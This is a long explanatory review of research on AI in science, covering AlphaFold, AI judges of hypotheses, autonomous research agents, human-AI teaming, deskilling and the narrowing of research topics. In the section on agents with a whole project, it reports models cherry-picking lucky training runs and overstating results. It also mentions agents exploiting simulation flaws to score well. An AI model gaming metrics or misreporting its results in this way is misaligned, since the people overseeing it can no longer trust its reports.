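The study found no clear response from drug researchers, but its estimate is too uncertain to rule one out. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 22 percent to a rise of about 34 percent, which includes the 16 to 25 percent rise found for basic research. The data also come mostly from published papers, while drug companies keep much of this work private, so the study may have missed some of their response.

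Hill and Stein doubt one possible explanation, that biologists had already solved the structures that matter for medicine. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them.

They think it more likely that a structure alone is not enough. Before a company tests thousands of molecules on a protein, it wants evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, and biologists get that from slow experiments on cells and animals. Papers on how the unsolved proteins relate to disease increased sharply from 2023, so drug research may follow later. For now, the bottleneck seems to have moved from finding these proteins' structures to establishing their role in disease.

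### How expertise complemented the predictions

Drug companies used expertise to decide which predictions to reject. Structural biologists mostly used it to turn predictions into more accurate structures, and other biologists used the predictions to choose new experiments. The AlphaFold results are therefore good evidence that predictions can make expert work easier, but they do not test whether the experts who are best at judging predictions gain the most.

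Zhengyi Yu addresses that question more directly in another 2026 working paper. According to Hill and Stein's summary, the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which widened the citation gap between the most and least cited scientists. Among customer-support agents, by contrast, novices gained most. Yu's finding does not support the disowned MIT preprint's claims about judgment, though, because productive scientists may also have had more money, staff or computing skills.

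In 2024 Gabriel Cavalli studied laboratories that were working on protein prediction when the first version of AlphaFold appeared in 2018. Those run by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists. This suggests that laboratories may need new kinds of expertise, such as computing skills, to benefit from AI.

Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that the number of experimental structures has held steady because many specialists have tenure and have spent years learning to solve structures, so they carry on even when a new structure adds little to the prediction. Top journals' continued interest in such papers counts against this explanation, but the journals probably rely on other structural biologists to review them.

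## Whether AI can judge ideas itself

Companies that had published research on a gene were better than their rivals at ignoring false leads about it. Such knowledge stays valuable only as long as AI can't evaluate ideas as well as the people who have it.

Evaluation involves three jobs: *checking* whether a finished result is correct, *forecasting* whether an experiment will work, and *choosing* which questions are worth asking. In a drug search, a scientist checks that the measurements support the conclusion, forecasts which molecules will bind, and chooses whether to spend years on the disease. A program could be excellent at one of these jobs and poor at another.

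### Checking finished work

Most sciences have nothing like Lean, so journals and conferences rely on reviewers, who often disagree. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

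AI reviewers are at least quick. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, describes refine.ink, a tool that returns detailed comments on a paper in 20 to 40 minutes for $50. Kirgis and colleagues compared several AI reviewers' comments with those of human experts on two papers written by AI agents. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the experts, such as hand-picked examples. But they listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts. The experts firmly rejected both finished papers, so the comparison can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

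A reviewer who only reads the text can also fail to notice that a reported experiment never took place. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced research papers, with fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80 percent of the tasks. A second program could check computing research by rerunning the code, but in biology someone would have to repeat the experiment.

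### Forecasting experiments

Language models have done surprisingly well at forecasting. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) took the abstracts of neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with a different outcome. Neuroscientists picked the real version 63 percent of the time and the models 81 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

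Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a sample of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. For unpublished studies, whose results the model could not have read, the correlation was 0.90.

Forecasts this good would save a laboratory many tests. Suppose 10 of 100 possible experiments would succeed. Without a forecast, the laboratory runs ten tests for each success on average. A forecaster that correctly classifies 81 percent of both the good and the bad experiments recommends about 25, 8 of them good, so the laboratory runs about three tests per success. A forecaster that is right 63 percent of the time recommends about 40, 6 of them good, so the laboratory runs more than six tests per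 success.

It is uncertain whether this accuracy carries over to choosing which new experiments to run. Luo and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues both used experiments that scientists had already thought worth running, and picking the likelier of two outcomes is easier than picking one experiment out of thousands. Models have also read a great deal written by people like the survey respondents, which helps them much more in predicting survey answers than in predicting how a new molecule will behave.

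In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect good rankings of hypotheses to become very valuable as AI makes new hypotheses almost free while laboratory tests stay expensive. They doubt that forecasts can replace the tests, partly because AI agents are particularly good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score well without solving the problem.

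### What thousands of scientists thought of AI's hypotheses

The largest test of AI's ideas and judgments, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used working scientists. The team collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, about 88 percent of them in biology and medicine and the rest in social science and chemistry. They left out the preprint archive arXiv because its papers are a standard part of AI training data, and a model might have remembered the authors' hypotheses.

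A language model extracted from each paper the puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded any background that revealed those hypotheses and asked 26 models to propose new hypotheses for the same puzzle. Each author received five AI proposals for their own paper, rated each for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, which produced 25,139 sets of ratings.

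The models rarely proposed a *null hypothesis*, which says that an expected effect is absent. For the gene PLA2G7, the null hypothesis would have been that blocking its protein does nothing to prevent heart attacks. Human authors proposed nulls in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, none of the models did.

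The most likely cause is that journals publish few null results, so few appear in the models' training data. Training chatbots to be agreeable is a less likely cause, because models without that training did not consistently propose more nulls. Giving the models the paper's introduction or letting them search the web did not close the gap. The human researchers did have one advantage over every model, because they knew their own preliminary results.

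The scientists were most willing to pursue proposals that resembled their own ideas. They also preferred safe proposals, giving more than twice as much weight to a proposal's probability of being true as to its novelty or feasibility. Proposals in the social sciences received the lowest ratings, though the differences between fields were small.

Scientists with more citations, publications or years in research were less willing to pursue the AI's proposals. Yet highly cited scientists rated the proposals about as novel, feasible and probable as other scientists did, so their reluctance did not come from thinking the ideas weaker. Bao and colleagues interpret it as a bias, although senior scientists may also have less room in their plans. All the respondents knew that the proposals came from AI, so the survey can't separate their reactions to the ideas from their reactions to the source.

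### AI as a judge of hypotheses

Bao and colleagues then gave three AI models the same rating instructions as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models rated nearly every idea in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Telling the models to use extreme scores barely spread their ratings out.

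The models also favoured AI-generated hypotheses, a preference the scientists' ratings do not support. DeepSeek R1 gave AI-generated hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the authors' hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36.

An evaluator that approves nearly everything is of little use in a search, because evaluators save tests by rejecting candidates. In the earlier example of 200 candidates, an expert had to reject nine in ten of the bad ones just to make up for the longer list.

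Models can learn to judge better from examples. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The method gives each hypothesis a score s and assumes that

chance of preferring A to B = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the chance that a scientist prefers A is e / (e + 1), or 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the scientists' preferences as closely as possible. On new pairs in biology, the model picked the hypothesis that the scientist thought more novel 69 percent of the time, the more feasible one 62 percent and the more probable one 67 percent. The best ready-made models of this type did little better than random guessing.

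For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the reviewers were judging whole papers, but it suggests that scientists' preferences are too inconsistent for any model to predict perfectly.

The three judges date from 2025. General-purpose models have improved since then but still seem weak at this task. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested ten recent models on 300 articles from six disciplines. Four of the models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored roughly 20 to 33 without tools and 47 to 52 with a structured set of tools. The tools raised their grade from E to D.

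### Models trained on what journals accepted

Journal publication decisions provide a much larger record of judgments than any survey can collect. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its question and theory but not its results or the authors' names. Then they trained language models on thousands of these pitches to predict the journal's tier.

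In management research, they also tested people on 120 new pitches. The 48 experts were journal editors and editorial board members, and the 174 juniors were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

| Evaluator | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25 percent |
| Eleven general-purpose AI models, average | 31.1 percent |
| One junior researcher, average | 31.7 percent |
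| One expert, average | 36.2 percent |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8 percent |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6 percent |
| Best model trained on journal records | 59.2 percent |

The majority votes leave out pitches with tied votes. In the other seven fields, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology. On the tenth of pitches they were most confident about, the models were right 94.6 percent of the time on average.

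Experts did only slightly better than juniors, and career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict who would be right.

The general-purpose models scored pitches too highly, as the AI judges in the survey did. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of pitches in a single tier. The models were much better at comparing two pitches. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 picked the one from the better journal about 78 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a trained model. Part of their weakness is therefore a tendency to avoid low scores, which developers may find easier to fix than an inability to rank ideas.

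But Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a journal's tier is only a rough guide to the quality of an idea. An editor who rated a pitch highly may have been right even if a minor journal published the article. The trained models also had 4,479 labelled examples of exactly what the test measured, while the editors relied on general experience.

A model trained this way learns what a field has rewarded, so it may reject unusual ideas that the field resists at first. Tastes also change. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 was right 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on recent records. The model trained on older records called too many pitches exceptional because top journals had since become harder to get into.

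*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations instead, and its judge works on later papers and on fields it was not trained on. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to build up and depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors. Both methods can help an editor with clear cases, but neither tests whether a program would recognise an idea that its field wrongly ignored.

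### Choosing questions

Another way to test AI's choices is to see whether it proposes the research that people go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computing research up to the end of 2025, then compared the agents' more than 90,000 proposals with the papers people published in 2026.

They compared the sources each proposal cited and the idea it put forward. A language model split every idea into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and looked for matches. Rarer matches counted for more. If half of the human papers matched another paper on an element, that element got a weight of 1, and if only one in eight did, it got 3 (the weight is −log₂ of the share).

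Human researchers don't agree much either. When Zhong and colleagues scored the human papers against one another, the idea score was only 11 to 14 percent, depending on the area. The AI proposals reached 26 percent of the human level for citations and 18 percent for ideas. Using up to 17 times as many agents did not close the gap.

The agents matched people more often on the problem and the motivation than on the approach and the plan, so they tended to find the topics researchers would take up but not the ways of tackling them. This differs slightly from Wolf's complaint that AI can't ask good questions, since the agents were weakest after they had found a reasonable problem.

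An AI proposal that matches no human paper could still be an opportunity that everybody missed. Experts tested this by rating proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most on expected chance of success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. Several of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger ones might do better.

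*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) tried to separate ideas from execution in economics. It compared 912 papers written entirely by AI, from a project at the University of Zurich, with 41 human papers from two leading journals. Models trained on publication records rated a short summary of each idea, and another AI model scored the execution, including the data, statistics and writing.

Li measured both gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The gap was 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution, so ideas account for 71 percent of their sum and execution for 29 percent. Only 7 of the 912 AI papers beat the typical human paper on both ideas and execution.

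The AI papers were also repetitive. About 74 percent used difference-in-differences, compared with 24 percent of the human papers. This method compares how two groups change after a policy affects only one of them. Li suggests that relying on one method limits the questions a program can address. AI and human papers scored about the same on routine checks of whether a result holds up under other assumptions.

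The 71 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. A top journal had already selected all 41 human papers, while the AI papers were everything the project had produced. The models that rated the ideas had learned to recognise what top journals publish, so they were bound to favour the human group to some extent. No human expert rated any of the papers, which Li lists as one of the study's limitations.

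### Agents with a whole project

A researcher also has to judge when to drop an approach, how much evidence is enough and whether the result is any good. Two studies in 2026 tested whether AI agents can make these judgments in AI research, where they can run every experiment themselves.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train a language model. The target was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had read about. After an adjustment for how slow its method was, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

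Both models overstated their findings. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest. If results vary by chance, the best of ten runs is typically about one and a half standard deviations above the average, even if the method does nothing. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People had to check every result, which cancels much of the saving.

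Newer models still did worse than the human method, even though they had probably read about it. GPT-6 Astra got furthest, by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 began to do the same but stopped after a few bad results. Having the idea was therefore not the only difficulty.

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and its own computers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

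The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computers. Most of the researchers' colleagues had predicted that errors would stop the agents. The agents' first hypotheses were also close to the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents then dropped these hypotheses too quickly, after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which one author called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

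Unlike the agents in Epoch's test, these did not hide or misrepresent their results. In a repeat on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers in mind and knew that AI had written the work.

Companies report better results on narrower tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still decide which ideas and results to pursue. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

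The average hides large differences between tasks. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models did Epoch's own work tasks to the standard it expects of an employee.

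### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. On a verifiable task, such as proving a theorem or making a program faster, a computer can score every attempt, and an agent can keep whatever raises its score. An agent that has to explain how language models take on different personas, as one agent in the Kirgis study had to, has no such score and must decide for itself what would count as an answer.

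The difference between the two kinds of task is well supported. AI solved famous problems in mathematics in the same year that the agents' papers failed. It is harder to show that the gap is growing, because that requires repeated tests of open-ended work. The Kirgis study covers only one point in time, and its co-authors include all three proponents of the chasm, so it is not independent support. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better on their open-ended task than models would have a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities AI research depends on are getting harder to measure.

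A good enough AI judge would narrow the gap by supplying the missing score. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research would allow quick progress through trial-and-error training. The models trained on scientists' ratings and journal records are early attempts at such a judge. When Gong and colleagues used journal tiers as the reward for a model that reasons before answering, it was right only 40.3 percent of the time, less often than any of the models that learned directly from the examples. A model rewarded by an imperfect judge may also learn to earn high scores without doing better research.

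### Whether a person and an AI do better together

These results don't measure how well scientists do with an AI model's help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and the results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something.

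How well people and AI did together depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on recognising birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. This is probably because people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

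The experiments mostly used older AI, but a later one found the same pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who couldn't scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Applied to research, this predicts that a scientist and an AI will work well together as long as the scientist is the better judge, and that her involvement will start to make decisions worse once the AI is better. The drug companies with knowledge of their genes were probably better judges than the AI. AI may already be better than the management editors, at least at guessing where a paper will be published.

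People and the model could divide the cases instead of judging each one together. Gong and colleagues suggest letting the model decide the cases where its confidence is high and sending the rest to people. This helps only if people do better than the model on those remaining cases. The study gives little reason to assume they would, since editors were no more accurate when they felt confident.

### Losing the ability to judge

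People who rely on AI may lose the skill to correct it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

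Trainees may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students given an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on an exam where chatbots weren't allowed. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. The size of the effect may not carry over to research judgment, which takes years longer to learn than school mathematics.

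Iyer, a research assistant, is more hopeful. She and her co-author argue that AI takes over data cleaning and routine analysis, so juniors can start interpreting results and proposing next steps sooner, and learn to judge that way. This is plausible if juniors still find out when they were wrong. But a trainee who tests only what a program recommends will see fewer failures and may not learn why the program rejected the rest.

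Heidari and Mohseni argue that science should keep these skills alive even if AI becomes better at every research task. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly without explaining why. People could use a vaccine it gave them, but could not continue the research if it were switched off. They also argue that confirming an AI is still accurate in a new field, or still pursuing human aims, requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on AI.

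One objection is that scientists lose skills all the time without harming science. Few researchers, for example, still calculate by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that the community as a whole must keep the ability to explain and challenge its results, but not every member needs it. A field could do this by training a minority of its researchers to work without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

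They would also leave the choice of questions to people, however good AI becomes at predicting what people want. Even if a program could predict an election perfectly, they say, its prediction would not replace the vote. This argument is about who has the right to decide, so better AI judges would not weaken it, but it does not guarantee that people will choose well.

How much a field would lose by relying on AI depends on which skills come from experience. Knowing how a gene works helped companies reject false leads, and trainees can gain that knowledge only by studying genes. But long experience did not make the management editors much better than doctoral students at placing pitches. Reliance on AI may therefore harm the ability to spot false results more than the ability to rate proposals.

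## Whether AI narrows or widens the range of research

Scientists who use the same AI programs may end up working on the same problems, which would be a loss for their field even if each of them did better work than before. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement about AI and creativity comes from confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far a single work departs from what came before, and diversity is how much the works in a set differ from one another. If ten chemists leave an old topic for the same new one, each has done something novel, but as a group they are no more diverse than before.

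### How accurate data can narrow a search

The *streetlight effect* is the tendency to search where data already exist. It is named after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he dropped them somewhere else, because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect can trap a group of people even when they reason perfectly and their data are accurate.

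In one version of their model, five people choose among five projects, and then choose again. Each project has a 70 percent chance of being worth nothing, a 10 percent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 15. Nobody learns what a project is worth until everyone has made a first choice. In the second period, people can switch to the best project anyone has tried. Several people can choose the same project and each earn its full value, much as many scientists can build on one finding.

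If they start with no data, they spread out and try all five projects. An untried project is worth 3.6 on average (0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15). The chance that at least one of the five is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, and the best of the five is worth 11.0 on average. Each person therefore earns about 14.6 over the two periods.

Now suppose everyone can see from the start that one project is worth 6. A person who tries an unknown project instead can expect 3.6 in the first period, which is 2.4 less. She has a 20 percent chance of finding a project worth 15, which would earn her an extra 9 in the second period, or 1.8 on average. Because 1.8 is less than 2.4, she chooses the known project both times. The others reason the same way, so each earns 12 and nobody finds the better project.

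The group loses because a discovery would have helped everyone. One person's attempt would cost her 2.4 but be worth 1.8 to each of the five people, or 9 in total. The table gives the results for different starting data.

| What everyone knows at the start | Average earnings per person | Chance that someone finds a project worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6 | 67 percent |
| One project is worth 0 | 13.5 | 59 percent |
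| One project is worth 6 | 12 | 0 |
| One project is worth 15 | 30 | 100 percent |
| The value of all five projects | 22.1 | 67 percent |

Learning about a decent project is worse for the group than learning about a worthless one, because people are tempted to stick with the decent project instead of looking for a great one. This problem only appears when great successes are fairly rare. If they were common, people would look for them on their own, and if they were extremely rare, the group would do best to settle for the decent project.

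### Hidden gems and missed genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment with 180 people. Groups of five searched five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, from least to most valuable. In some rounds, everyone could see at the start what one mountain contained. When it was a ruby, groups earned about 5 percent less than groups with no data. They also explored a much smaller share of the other mountains, and if there was a diamond, they were 56 percent less likely to find it. Even so, some participants explored, though the model predicts that nobody in this situation would.

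Competition weakened the effect. When only three people could share a gem's value, showing them a ruby no longer reduced earnings, although groups still explored less. When only one person could receive the value, showing the ruby made no difference. Science seems closer to the cooperative version, since Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that a follow-on project receives about 79 percent as many citations as a similar project that came first.

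They then looked for the same pattern in research on the genes behind 5,519 diseases. Two rare diseases illustrate it. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Later research concentrated on that gene, and scientists did not identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early research on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers then searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

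Across all the diseases, those whose best lead in 2000 was moderately promising were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads. Diseases with a middling lead may differ in other ways, so the economists also used a chance difference between diseases. Scientists can study a human gene more cheaply if mice have a version of it, and they tend to study such genes first. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be middling leads. The economists' main estimate is that a middling early lead makes a breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delays it by 2.8 years.

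The size of that effect depends on what counts as a breakthrough. The database scores a gene partly by how many sources support its link to the disease, so a gene that nobody studies cannot score highly, however important it is. Some diseases may also have no strong gene to find, but the delay remained when the economists kept only diseases for which somebody eventually found one. As in the gem experiment, competition helped. A middling lead cut the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points where few scientists worked on a disease, but had no clear effect where many did.

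None of this research measured AI itself. The concern is that programs learn from records scientists created while following one another. A program can recommend well-studied options with more confidence because it has more data on them. Tranchero's study of drug companies was about false positives, but Hoelzemann and colleagues think the greater danger may be false negatives, meaning good candidates that nobody tests.

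### Papers that use AI cover less ground

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on the range of science. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and its labels largely agreed with those of experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75 percent of the total.

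Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. These numbers give the paper a position on a kind of map, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers took 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found the centre of the group and measured the distance to the farthest paper. They called this distance the *knowledge extent*. They did the same for 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

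The typical extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. AI papers were also more concentrated around a few problems.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier paper cited each other less when that paper used AI. The number of citations among them, as a share of the number possible, was 22 percent lower. Hao and colleagues describe this pattern as a star, with many papers citing one famous result and few citing each other. Authors who don't read each other's work may repeat it without knowing.

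The researchers examined why AI was common in some areas and rare in others. A topic's popularity, existing impact and funding made almost no difference, but the availability of data did, as one would expect from the streetlight effect.

### Doubts about the cause

Hao and colleagues compare AI papers with other papers, rather than science before and after AI. They write that adopting AI "shrinks" the collective volume of topics, but their measure cannot show that any topic has disappeared. Fewer than one in a hundred papers used AI. If these were all additions to what scientists would have published anyway, the range of science as a whole would have stayed the same or grown. It would shrink only if AI drew scientists away from other topics, which is plausible given how many more citations AI papers received, but the study doesn't measure this. The 4.63 percent figure refers to a distance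 on the map, not a drop in the number of topics studied.

Some of the narrowing may come from shared vocabulary. Papers that use AI tend to mention terms such as neural networks and training data in their abstracts, which may place them closer together on the map even when they study different diseases or materials.

The advantage to individual scientists is also hard to interpret. Hao and colleagues could identify AI users only by their AI papers, so people who publish a lot are more likely to count as users. If AI papers were spread among scientists purely by chance, at the overall rate of 0.75 percent, someone with 100 papers would have a 53 percent chance of having at least one, and someone with 10 would have a 7 percent chance. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that AI users were simply better researchers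 from the start, but they say they can't fully establish that AI was the cause.

The study also misses any use of AI that a paper's title or abstract doesn't mention, such as asking a chatbot for ideas. Most of its evidence comes from the decades before such programs existed.

### More novelty in each paper

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion from 1.1 million papers published between 2004 and 2024. They measured each paper's novelty in two ways. A paper has high *recombinant novelty* if it cites journals that other papers rarely cite together. It has *object novelty* if it is the first to use a phrase that at least one later paper also uses.

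After adjusting for field, year and features such as the number of authors, they found that AI papers were 16 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for recombinant novelty and 5 points more likely to introduce a new phrase. AI papers were also more likely to be among the most cited in their field.

The type of novelty depended on how the scientists used AI. Some applied an existing model to their own data, as a biologist might run standard image-recognition software on pictures of cells. Others altered a model to suit their problem.

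| Use of AI | Extra chance of top-tenth recombinant novelty | Extra chance of a new phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Applying an existing model | 19.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Altering a model for the problem | 12.0 points | 10.2 points |

Ding and colleagues admit that the advantage in recombination may be partly, perhaps largely, automatic. A biologist who uses image-recognition software has to cite papers on both computing and cells, which is an unusual combination whether or not she discovers anything. The result for new phrases may have a similar weakness, since people who build a new version of a model usually name it.

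Their finding is compatible with that of Hao and colleagues. If 50 biologists applied the same software to the same widely available cell images, each paper might score well for recombination, but all 50 would lie close together on the map. Ding and colleagues scored papers one at a time, so their results provide little information about the range the papers cover together.

Research funding may show the same pattern. Ding and colleagues cite an analysis of applications to the US National Institutes of Health, which found that proposals written with AI's help were more likely to be funded but more similar to earlier research.

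### Ideas that resemble one another

Brainstorming experiments show a similar pattern on a small scale. In one that Youngblood and colleagues describe, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Those who worked without AI had ideas that were all different. With ChatGPT, 94 percent of the ideas overlapped with others, and nine participants independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another experiment, short stories written with AI's help were individually more creative but more alike.

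The likely reason is that everybody was using the same model. A language model tends to give the most probable answers, so people who ask it similar questions get similar replies. One study found that each person's ideas were as varied with ChatGPT as with a tool that didn't use AI, but the group's ideas became more alike, so users can't easily notice the problem. Using several models, or deliberately adding randomness, can restore some of the variety.

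Toys and stories are very different from research, and most of these experiments pooled the work of people who never saw each other's ideas. Scientists do see each other's ideas and have a reason to avoid duplicating work. But most of the economics papers written entirely by AI used the same statistical method, which suggests that the problem can occur in research too.

### Neglected genes and familiar diseases

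Data can also draw attention to what people have ignored. According to figures cited in Tranchero's *Data-Driven Search and Innovation* (2021), 22 percent of publications about genes refer to just 1 percent of genes. Scientists traditionally chose a few genes to test against a disease, usually because earlier work or theory pointed to them. A genome-wide association study covers all the genes at once, so scientists don't have to choose which ones to test.

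Tranchero compared 8,661 links between genes and diseases that genome-wide association studies introduced with several hundred thousand links from the traditional approach. The genome-wide links were 154 percent more likely to involve a gene that nobody had connected with any disease before 2005, and about a third more likely to be among the 5 percent of links that attracted the most follow-up research.

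The advantage was greater for genes that are hard to study, such as those with no counterpart in mice. For genes that scientists already knew well, the traditional approach produced more of the influential links. This agrees with his later finding that companies with knowledge of a gene were better at judging predictions about it. Scientists chose which method to use, so the comparison does not show that the method caused the difference, and a much-studied link is not necessarily correct.

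The genome-wide studies widened the choice of genes more than the choice of diseases. Researchers still had to decide whose DNA to collect, and they mostly chose patients with diseases that were already well studied. Tranchero calls this kind of search "within-paradigm" because it can connect only genes and diseases that scientists have already identified. In a summary of the project, Tranchero says its discoveries were influential but consolidated existing paradigms instead of opening new lines of research. In Boden's terms, the method is good at combination and exploration but doesn't change the rules.

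### Streetlights and floodlights

Whether a tool narrows or widens research depends largely on which options it gives people information about. AlphaFold offered a prediction for almost every known protein, and Hill and Stein found that basic research then shifted towards the less-studied ones. A program that learns only from published papers is most useful on subjects that many people have already written about. In the model with five projects, the first case corresponds to knowing the value of all five, which gives each person 22.1, and the second to knowing the value of only one decent project, which gives each person 12.

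Hoelzemann and colleagues urge governments to fund broad sources of data, which they call "floodlights", such as the Human Genome Project and Landsat satellite images. They also suggest that organisations should sometimes hold back early results that are promising but not outstanding. This conflicts with the usual advice to share data as soon as possible, and it would do harm if the early result turned out to be the best available.

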